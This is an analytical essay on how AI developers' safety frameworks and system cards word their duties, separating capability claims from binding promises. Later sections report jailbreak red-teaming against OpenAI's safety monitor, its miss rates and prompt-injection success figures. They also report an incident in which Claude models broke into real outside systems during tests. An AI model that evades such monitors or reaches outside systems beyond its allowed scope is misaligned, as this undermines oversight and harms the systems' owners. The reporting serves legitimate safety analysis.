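# Capability Language and Obligation Language in AI Developers' Safety Documents

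## The documents in which AI developers describe their safety practices

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how they keep those models safe. Some sentences in these documents describe what a safeguard can do or what it is for, while others commit the company to act. Two such sentences about the same safeguard can leave the company with very different duties.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used both capability language and obligation language to describe its protections against people who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. In an October 2024 entry on its running page of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described protections still under development as "being designed to prevent misuse of capabilities that could enable severe harm". Version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*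 (2026), which took effect in July 2026, states that "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's name for a tier of safeguards that includes "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which are separate models that screen what users type and what Claude answers. The promise applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons.

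If someone got past the screening and extracted dangerous instructions, the 2024 sentence would still be true, because Anthropic was designing the protections to prevent this, even though they failed. The sentence would be false only if Anthropic had not been building such protections or had been building them for another purpose, and an outsider would struggle to find that out. Anthropic was open about this, introducing the passage as "non-binding descriptions" of its plans.

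The same incident would not, by itself, break the 2026 promise either. Anthropic promised to maintain a level of protection, but said it "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who keep adapting. It can also change the specific measures, as long as the new ones are at least as robust. But switching off the classifiers without an equally strong replacement would break the promise, and anyone who could show that Anthropic had done so would have a case against the company.

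The 2024 wording is capability language, which describes what a system, safeguard or company is able, built or intended to do, without promising that anyone will do it. The 2026 wording is obligation language, which binds a developer to do or not do something, so that a later failure counts as a breach. The contrast is fairly clear, but the 2026 promise appears in a table column headed "our plan as a company", while a footnote to that column describes its contents as "commitments". A reader therefore has to look beyond the verb, first to the kind of document the sentence appears in.

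### The four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework applies to models that do not exist yet, and it remains in effect until the company revises or replaces it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

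When developers release a model, they publish a model card that reports the tests they ran, the limits they found and the safeguards they put in place. A system card reports the same things and also covers the product around the model. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites a survey of 32,111 model cards that found developers filled in the template very unevenly. Cards mostly describe work that the developer's staff have already done. Anthropic's policy has sign-off procedures for risk reports and for changes to the policy, but its governance section has none for system cards.

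Risk reports are newer, and Anthropic made them a regular requirement in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. Each report assesses the overall risk from the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A new report is due every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic has released a model in the meantime. It covers every publicly available model and some that Anthropic uses only internally, including at least any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

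Anthropic's specialists draft the report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Most of the report covers the present and the recent past, including any cases where practice departed from the previous report, but Anthropic must also outline how it will keep monitoring and reducing the risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but cautioned that they still rest largely on what the company reports about itself.

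A few companion documents are easy to confuse with these four frameworks. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and a separate compliance framework for legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with rules in California and the European Union, and stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Microsoft's main safety framework is also titled Frontier Governance Framework.

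### From the first framework to twelve

The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published a beta version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies committed to publishing a safety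 framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The text also sets out what a company's framework should show. Signatories will assess risks across a model's life and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They will state in advance what they intend to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is very plain obligation language.

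Other parts of the commitments are looser. The signatories described the commitments as voluntary and said that their approaches might change, in which case they would publish their reasons. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, the role of governments in defining thresholds, and the sharing of confidential information with governments. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their adherence.

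01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The Paris deadline evidently had some effect, because seven of the twelve developers that now have a framework published their first version in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. The dates below come from Zhu's collection of every public version up to September 2026.

| Developer | Current framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
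| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 (beta) | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | 1.0, July 2024 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 |
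| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025 (as Frontier AI Framework) | 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | February 2025 |
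| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | February 2025 (draft, as Risk Management Framework) | June 2026 |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability.

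The count of twelve has not changed since December 2025. At that time METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories that had published no such document: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

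### Why readers look for commitments in a framework

Definitions of a framework differ somewhat. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines frameworks as documents that describe how companies "plan to manage risks". On that definition, a framework could consist entirely of descriptions and plans. METR expects commitments as well. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the standpoint of an imaginary developer, begins with the statement that the framework "outlines our commitments for evaluating and mitigating systemic risks". Under the template, model cards describe which risks apply to a particular model.

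METR's expectation fits the Seoul text better, and it also fits the timing of the documents. A company's promise is useful to outsiders only if it comes before the company is tempted to break it. By the time a card appears, the company has usually run the tests and decided to release the model, so the card can record that decision but not constrain it. A framework can constrain the decision because the company sets a rule and its trigger, the condition under which the rule applies, before it knows which model will meet that condition.

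OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that reach certain levels of capability. A model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Readers need both documents to check whether OpenAI kept its rule, because the framework sets the requirement and the later report identifies a model it applies to.

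The type of document also affects how to read the grammar. OpenAI's rule for the High level begins "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until", and the rest of the sentence requires the company to have sufficiently minimized the risks. The rule is in the present tense, without "will" or "must". In a card, such a sentence would most naturally report what the company does at the time of writing. Zhu, who traced 710 commitments through successive versions of frameworks, counted present-tense statements of practice among the strongest commitments, reasoning that companies use the present tense in policy documents for standing rules. Zhu excluded cards from the study because they report how a company applied its practices at one point in time. Zhu's reading of the present tense is a reasonable interpretation, but a company's lawyers could offer another.

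The division of labor is rough, since companies also make promises outside their frameworks. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Under its current policy, when Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. The description therefore creates a duty, though the company can meet it by reporting that it has stopped doing what it described.

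Many sentences in the frameworks commit developers to little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) puts extracts from all twelve frameworks side by side. Amazon's development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, whereas OpenAI's efforts to draw out a model's full abilities "are designed to detect" such thresholds, and xAI listed procedures that it "may utilize". METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

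Two assessments suggest that the commitments are often too imprecise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers the same twelve developers, found commitments so vague that readers could hardly determine whether a company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judged that the documents had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

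### Who relies on the wording

Regulators have become the most consequential readers of these documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach behind California's frontier AI law, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Some laws now refer to these documents directly, and California's requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

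An auditor needs a statement definite enough to test. Anthropic has pledged to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. Whether the reviewer should count a missing report as a failure depends on whether the policy says "we will publish" or "we aim to publish". Researchers who score and compare frameworks have to make the same distinction for every sentence they classify.

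Customers have more practical concerns. A biology laboratory that wants to build on Claude can read in Anthropic's policy that classifiers will screen its requests and that trusted users can get exemptions. It would look to the system card for a particular model's test results.

Staff may depend most directly on the wording. Anthropic's employees can report possible noncompliance with the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company has promised to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. Before reporting a lapsed safeguard, an employee must work out whether the company had promised to keep it running.

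## Five kinds of statement about safety

A developer can describe one safeguard in at least five ways. It might say that its platform supports testing by outsiders, that it uses outside testers, that it aims to use them, that it may use them where appropriate, or that it will not release a model without an outside test. A hurried reader could conclude from any of these that outsiders will test the next model, but only the last is a promise the reader can hold the developer to.

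The table sorts such statements by what would make them false or broken. A description is false if it doesn't match the facts. A promise is neither true nor false when the company makes it, but the company can break it later.

| Kind | Typical words | What makes it false or broken | When this could come to light | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability language | "can", "supports", "designed to" | False if the system lacks the ability, or if the developer built it for another purpose | From the day of publication | Anyone with enough access to try the system; for its purpose, mostly insiders |
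| Practice statement | "we test", "we use" | False if the developer was not doing this when it wrote; out of date if it later stopped | From the day of publication, and again whenever the practice changes | Staff, contractors who do the work, auditors with access to records |
| Statement of aim | "we aim to", "we plan to", "we expect to" | False if the developer had no such aim or expectation; missing the aim does not make it false | From the day of publication in principle, but often late or never | The people who make the plans, and anyone who sees their internal messages |
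| Discretion clause | "may", "as appropriate", "if deemed necessary" | Almost nothing, because acting and not acting both fit the words | Hardly ever | Hardly anyone, since conduct alone reveals nothing |
| Obligation language | "will", "must", "will not ... unless" | Broken if the developer fails to do what it promised, or does what it ruled out, when the trigger and scope apply | Only after publication, when a deadline passes or the forbidden act occurs | The public, for a release; staff and auditors, for internal steps |

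An outside tester with access can check on publication day whether a platform supports testing. Nobody can check until later whether the company kept a promise about next year's models, but the promise may then be easier to check than an aim, because a company's actions are usually easier to establish than its intentions.

One sentence can also mix two kinds. In "We will maintain safeguards designed to prevent misuse", the company promises to maintain the safeguards and describes them in capability language.

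### Describing and committing

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin objected to the assumption that a statement can only describe facts, truly or falsely. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin called such utterances "performatives" and contrasted them with "constatives", which are true or false.

Promises were among Austin's main examples. Someone who promises without intending to keep his word has still promised. He has acted in bad faith, but his promise is not a false report of what was in his mind. Austin distrusted the idea that the real promise is an inward act, because it lets every promise-breaker say he never meant it. He preferred the saying "our word is our bond". This is useful for judging safety documents, because outsiders can rarely find out what a company's executives privately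 intended, but they can establish a breach from the words and the later conduct alone.

The words have to come from the right person in the right circumstances. Austin separated "misfires", where the act fails altogether, from "abuses", where it succeeds but the speaker is insincere or does not follow through. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces a name has not named the ship. If an engineer writes on a personal blog that the company will always use outside testers, the promise probably misfires in the same way, whereas a framework that the board has approved is clearly a statement by the company.

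Austin later gave up the sharp division, since stating a fact is also something a speaker does, and sorted speech acts into five classes. One class, the commissives, covers acts that commit the speaker to a course of action. John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, kept that class but rebuilt the system on more consistent principles. An important one is direction of fit, which is whether the words must match the world or the world must match the words.

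Searle borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If all goes well, the two lists match. But if the man buys pork chops instead of bacon and the detective writes "bacon", the detective can correct his list by changing the word to "pork chops", while the shopper cannot fix his own mistake by editing his list.

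A system card describes what a company has done. If the card describes a test that never took place, the company can correct it, though it may still have to answer for misleading people in the meantime. In a safety framework, a company may promise to test a model before release. If it then releases the model untested, it has broken that promise, and rewriting the framework afterward does not undo the breach.

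Searle wrote the two kinds of act as formulas:

- Assertion: ⊢ ↓ B(p). The sign ⊢ marks the purpose of the act, which is to vouch for the truth of some proposition, p. The speaker expresses a belief, B, in p, and the downward arrow means that the words have to fit the world.
- Commitment: C ↑ I (S does A). C marks the purpose of the act, which is to commit the speaker, S, to a future action, A. The speaker expresses an intention, I, and the upward arrow means that the world has to come to fit the words.

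A commitment is always about something the speaker will do. "We will run classifiers on every request" is a commitment because running them is up to the company. "Our classifiers will block requests for weapons instructions" also contains "will", but the classifiers do the blocking, so on its face it is a prediction about a system and belongs with capability language.

Discretion clauses fit less neatly, because Searle described giving permission as removing an existing restriction. A developer that writes "we may share our results with governments" was usually free to do so anyway, so the clause changes nothing on its own. Such a clause matters when it makes an exception to an obligation, as in "we will publish our test results, but may withhold sensitive ones".

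### Promising, intending and predicting

Statements of aim are the hardest to separate from promises. Austin listed "intend" and "plan" among the commissives, while admitting that declaring an intention differs from giving an undertaking. Searle removed "intend" from the list because intending is not a speech act, although expressing an intention usually is. Neither point establishes what a company owes people after it tells them its plans.

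David Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, distinguishes the duties created by a prediction, an announced decision and a promise. Suppose Ann is organizing a coach to a demonstration on Saturday and asks Ben on Friday whether to keep him a seat. Ben has not decided, but he predicts that he will come. He must not deliberately mislead her, he needs reasonable grounds for the prediction, and he should warn her if it turns out to be wrong, but he does not have to go. He would have much the same duties if he told her he had decided to go. Only a promise would oblige him to go, and warning her in time that he wasn't coming would not fulfill it.

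By the same reasoning, a developer that writes "we expect to publish the report by June" owes its readers an honest estimate, decent grounds for it, and a warning if the date slips. If the company misses the date without telling them, it has done something wrong even though it hasn't broken a promise.

Owens also pointed out that speakers can opt out of promising. If Ben says he has decided to go but isn't promising, Ann can still sensibly plan on his coming, though he has no duty to go. Anthropic opted out when it described the contents of its roadmap as goals rather than hard commitments. Speakers can opt out of honesty only by withdrawing or weakening the statement itself.

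The philosopher T. M. Scanlon traced the duty to keep a promise to the expectations that the promise creates. Mark van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, quotes Scanlon's central rule, Principle F, in full. It applies when a speaker voluntarily and intentionally leads a listener to expect the speaker to do something. The speaker must know that the listener wants this assurance, must act in order to give it, and must have good reason to think they have succeeded. Both must also know all of this about each other. The speaker must then do what they led the listener to expect, unless the listener releases them or there is some special justification for not doing it.

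On this view, a company could bind itself without writing "promise" or "commit". If it deliberately assured a regulator that outsiders would test its next model, and both sides knew that the regulator wanted that assurance and had received it, the company would have to arrange the test. This view is attractive for documents that companies write partly to reassure people.

Owens objected that a prediction can reassure people as well as a promise can, without binding anyone. Suppose Ann will enjoy a party only if Ben stays away. Ben tells her that he would love to come, but his doctor expects vaccine side effects to keep him in bed for 48 hours. Ann is relieved, and has better reason to be than if Ben had only said he meant to stay home. If the doctor is wrong, Ben is free to go to the party, though perhaps he should warn her. If he had promised to stay away, he would not be free to go. Scanlon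 accepted that a warning is enough for ordinary assertions, but Owens argued that people's interest in reliable information cannot explain why promises demand more.

Owens thinks a promise gives its recipient the authority to decide whether the promiser must keep it, and that people often want this authority for its own sake. This view explains better than Scanlon's rule why "we expect to" and "we will" differ even when readers are equally confident of the outcome.

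Many framework commitments fall short of ordinary promises. Owens argued that someone who keeps the right to change his mind and give a warning instead of doing what he said has not handed over authority. Developers can revise their own frameworks, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed only to publish their reasons if they changed their approaches. A rule in a framework therefore binds the company until it issues a new version. The rule is still obligation language, because the company can breach it while the current version is in force.

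### Three developers on day 100

Suppose that developers A, B and C have behaved identically. Each runs a portal through which outsiders can test its unreleased models, and outsiders have tested all four of the models that each has released so far. On day 0 each publishes one sentence:

- A: "Our platform supports testing by outside evaluators before release."
- B: "We use outside evaluators to test our models before release."
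- C: "We will release no model without a test by outside evaluators."

On day 100 each releases a fifth model that no outsider has tested.

Developer A has broken no commitment. Its sentence is true on both days because its portal worked on day 0 and still works. A may have misled people if it chose "supports" hoping they would read it as "uses", especially if it already planned to skip the next test. But a critic would need evidence of what A was thinking on day 0, and the untested release alone does not provide it.

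Developer B's sentence was true on day 0 and is doubtful on day 100. B could say that the sentence described a habit and that one lapse in five does not end a habit, but that defense gets weaker with each untested release. B is more clearly at fault for leaving the sentence uncorrected. People who rely on it now have a false belief about the fifth model, and by Owens's reasoning B owed them a warning once it knew it would skip the test. B would not have been at fault if it had corrected the sentence on day 90. However, if the sentence appeared in a safety framework, readers could take it as a standing rule, as Zhu does with present-tense policy statements, and B would then be in the same position as C.

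Developer C broke its promise when it released the model. It did not necessarily lie, since on day 0 it may have fully intended to test everything. Even if C had given a warning on day 90, it would still have broken its promise, which was to test and not just to report on testing. C could have avoided this by formally changing its policy before the release. Critics could then have attacked the change, but could not have accused C of breaking a rule in force.

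If a fourth developer had written "we aim to use outside evaluators", it would be at fault for releasing an untested model only if it had never really had that aim, or had dropped it without telling anyone. A fifth that wrote "we may use outside evaluators" could ignore them indefinitely without contradicting its statement. All five untested models pose the same risk to the public.

### Why the verb does not settle the kind

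Real documents are rarely as clear as those sentences, and their verbs are an unreliable guide. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* separates what is possible in particular circumstances (ability), what is possible or necessary given the evidence (likelihood), and what a body of rules permits or requires (duty). English often uses the same verb for more than one of these.

According to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's approach in *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977), as set out in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a listener interprets a modal verb against a background such as the law or the available evidence. "John must go to jail", said in view of the law, is true if he goes to jail in every possible world compatible with what the law provides. "John must have been the murderer" is interpreted against the evidence and imposes no duty. In the same way, "evaluators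 must have full access" sets a requirement, while "evaluators must have had full access" is a guess about the past.

Henning, Macher and colleagues (2022), in *MIST*, labeled 3,737 modal verbs in scientific papers, which resemble system cards more than contracts do. They labeled each verb by its meaning in context, and more than a fifth received more than one label. "Must" usually expressed a requirement, with 444 labels for requirements and 63 for inferences. The meaning of "may" was much less predictable. It received 257 labels for speculation, 205 for options, 153 for abilities of a system or person, and only 25 for permission, duty or desire. The study did not cover "will".

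Readers nevertheless put a lot of weight on these words. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked people to score sentences from 0, for no obligation, to 5, for a clear one. Adding an expression such as "must" or "should" to everyday sentences that imposed no real duty raised people's average score from 1.90 to 3.33. The average from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 0.10 to 4.90. GPT-4o also underrated genuine duties stated without such an expression, giving them an average of 0.30, compared with 3.11 from people. Someone who searches a framework for "must" and "will" may likewise count statements that impose no duty and miss duties that are worded differently.

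Austin noticed that "I shall be there" can be a promise, a statement of intention or a forecast. He concluded that no single test of grammar or vocabulary would identify performatives, and pointed to other clues, including the circumstances and even the title of a document. A more reliable approach is to ask what later event would count as a breach, which a reader can do by trying to finish the sentence "The developer will have broken this if, after publication, it ...".

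A statement is an obligation if the company could breach it by doing or failing to do something, even if it was honest when it wrote the statement. It describes a capability or a practice if it can be faulted only for being untrue or out of date. It states an aim if the company could make an honest effort and fall short without breaking its word. It is discretionary if it leaves the company free to do as it likes.

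"By March we will be able to halt a training run within an hour" states a future capability, even though it contains "will". A strict reader might take it as a promise to build that capability by March, but the company could keep that promise and still let every run continue, however dangerous.

"No model leaves without review" has no modal verb and does not mention the company. It might be just a boast about current practice if it appeared on a recruitment poster, but under the heading "Release rules" in a safety framework it is an obligation, which the company would break by releasing an unreviewed model.

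"We are committed to responsible development" uses the language of obligation, but it is hard to name an act that would break it. OpenAI's rule against deploying models at the High level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks is more specific. OpenAI would break that rule by releasing such a model too early, although "sufficiently" leaves room to argue about when that is.

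## Statements about what a system or safeguard can do

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the protections against misuse as "a layered safety stack designed to impede and disrupt threat actors". The release led to a dispute over an obligation in OpenAI's framework, but this sentence is pure capability language. Whether it is true depends on which of four claims a reader takes from it:

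- Existence: OpenAI has these safeguards and runs them.
- Purpose: OpenAI built them to hinder attackers.
- Ability: they can hinder attackers, at least under some conditions.
- Result: they did hinder attackers, at a rate that someone measured.

The sentence literally states only that the system or safeguard exists and what it is for. Many readers will probably also infer that it can serve that purpose, and some will assume that it achieves a good result.

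### The evidence for each claim

One layer of the stack is a two-part monitor. A fast classifier picks out exchanges about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, the Safety Reasoner, which assesses how dangerous each one is and whether to block it.

Employees and auditors can confirm from settings and logs that the monitor is running. An outside user can check this only roughly, because a refusal may come from the model's own training rather than the monitor. OpenAI reported a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both parts, which presumably means they were almost always running.

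Evidence of purpose comes from design records and engineering choices. OpenAI drew up profiles of likely attackers and set the first classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It also tuned the monitor to miss as few dangerous exchanges as possible, even though this caused many false alarms. A company that cared only about keeping customers happy would have accepted more misses to reduce false alarms, so these choices are decent evidence that OpenAI meant what it wrote.

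Showing what a safeguard can do requires testing it against realistic attacks, but the word "can" doesn't specify how often it works. A monitor that blocks one attack and misses the next fifty still "can" block attacks. A single success is much more informative when the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas a defense has to succeed nearly every time. OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex through 15 simulated hacking exercises, counted each as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and recorded 12 passes. The result depended on the test, since Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the same model solved none of the challenges in one of its own sets of multi-stage scenarios.

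OpenAI tested the Safety Reasoner on a deliberately hard set of examples, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor flagged 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers (recall). Only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were in fact dangerous (precision). It may do better on ordinary traffic than on these hard cases. But some attacks never reach the Safety Reasoner, because the first classifier can miss up to a tenth of cybersecurity content.

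### Why "designed to" stays true when a safeguard fails

OpenAI also had testers attack the Safety Reasoner (red-teaming). In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a safeguard that work across many different requests. They submitted 21, of which six worked completely and 14 partly. In another 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases that the Safety Reasoner should have blocked but did not. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests that OpenAI had supplied.

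None of this makes "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors" false, just as a successful attack would not have falsified Anthropic's 2024 description of its protections. A safeguard's failure is only indirect evidence against a claim about its purpose. OpenAI's claim would be false if internal messages showed that the engineers had always known the monitor could not work and that the company launched it for appearances.

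The verbs also limit what is claimed. A monitor "impedes" an attacker by increasing the time needed to get a dangerous answer from one hour to ten, even if the attacker eventually gets it.

OpenAI published these figures in the same card and listed undiscovered jailbreaks among the remaining risks. It judged the risk small enough mainly because universal jailbreaks are hard to find and other layers can still catch people who use one. The institute's ten hours make the first reason look rather weak, though OpenAI noted that skilled testers found jailbreaks faster than others, and most attackers are probably less skilled than the institute's staff.

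### Eight statements from recent documents

The table below sorts eight statements from 2026. The OpenAI statements come from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the company's earlier post about Astra. The Anthropic statements come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Those about the successors released in November come from the announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and from the new system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

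| Statement | Source | Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse" | Anthropic, on Fable 5.2 | Existence and purpose, with a hint of ability in "strong" | Fable has no such safeguards, or Anthropic built them for another reason |
| "built to deliver these models safely and at scale" | OpenAI, on GPT-5.6's safeguards | Purpose | OpenAI had some other aim |
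| "designed to block the same dual-use, potentially risky exchanges as Fable 5" | Anthropic, on Fable 5.1's safeguards | Purpose | Anthropic meant them to block a different range of exchanges |
| "monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity" | OpenAI, on Astra | Ability | The monitoring has no means of stopping anything |
| "safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks" | Anthropic, on Fable 5.1 | Ability, worded as a result but without a rate | Read strictly, one such task that Fable completes |
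| "highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis" | Mowshowitz, quoting Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 | Ability | The model is of little use for such work |
| "robustness climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%" | OpenAI, on Astra | Result | OpenAI's records show other rates |
| "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | Anthropic, on Fable 5.1 | Result of a search | Anthropic had already found one |

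Anthropic used "prevent" for Fable 5.1's safeguards two pages into the card, and "designed to block" a page later. "Prevent" is the riskier word because a single failure could refute it. Few readers would take it that strictly, but they can't tell how many failures it allows. Anthropic also predicted that its classifiers "will continue to block some benign or borderline uses", which is capability language despite the "will".

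The value of the last statement in the table depends on how hard Anthropic and its testers looked for critical jailbreaks. The statement would remain true even if somebody found one the day after publication.

### "Supports", "enables", "helps" and "robust"

Anthropic's remark about "supporting" research rests on an exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. According to passages Mowshowitz quoted, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both findings fit the word "supporting", because a tool can support a project that fails. The participants' opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of its higher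 threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it.

"Enables" often means that an option exists and someone else decides whether to use it. The cloud version of Codex runs with network access off by default, which reduces the risk of data leaks and of malicious instructions from websites. But OpenAI also wrote "We enable users to decide" which sites the agent can reach. The protection therefore depends on each user's settings, and readers can't tell from the option how many users keep the safer settings.

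"Helps" is weaker still. OpenAI wrote that its security programs "help ensure emerging threats are identified and blocked quickly". As written, the sentence is false only if the programs contribute nothing, but without "help", one slow response could refute it.

A claim that a system or safeguard is "robust" needs to specify which attacks it resists and over how many attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI called the safeguards for GPT-5.6 "our most robust yet", and in September it described Astra as "significantly more robust than its predecessors". Such rankings indicate the direction of change but not the level of protection. OpenAI did report the level for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks on average, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about eighteenfold.

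That is a big improvement, but an attacker may be able to keep trying. If a model resists each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it resists all n attempts with probability pⁿ. At 99.79%, that is about 81% for 100 attempts and 12% for 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and a model may resist some kinds of attack every time. OpenAI measured resistance to repeated attempts more directly in one of its jailbreak tests, where Astra succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. It ran those tests without the classifiers that protect the product, so the results apply only to the model itself.

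### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Auditors have long had to distinguish between whether a safeguard is well designed and whether it works in practice. Technology companies that handle customers' data often commission a SOC 2 report, a type of audit devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly six to twelve months.

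A company might require that employees who leave lose access to its models within a day. To assess the design, an auditor would check whether the procedure would achieve this if staff followed it, for instance whether it requires someone to tell the security team about each departure. To assess operation, the auditor would compare the last day of work with the day access ended for a sample of people who left during the year.

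When auditors call a control "suitably designed", they make a stronger claim than a developer who says a safeguard is "designed to" do something. The auditors have concluded that the control would work if staff ran it as described, whereas "designed to" describes only a purpose. A developer could therefore accurately use "designed to" in a system card for a badly conceived safeguard that would fail an audit of its design.

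Anthropic's tests of its own models are an example of good design and bad operation. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

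If Anthropic had written that its test environments were "designed to be closed", the statement would have been true even while some of them had outside connections. The design may well have been sound, since a model with no outside connection would have struggled to reach outside systems. But the environments Anthropic ran did not match the design. An auditor who read only the plans would probably have missed the fault. An auditor who checked a sample of live environments for outside connections could have found it, provided the sample included an affected one.

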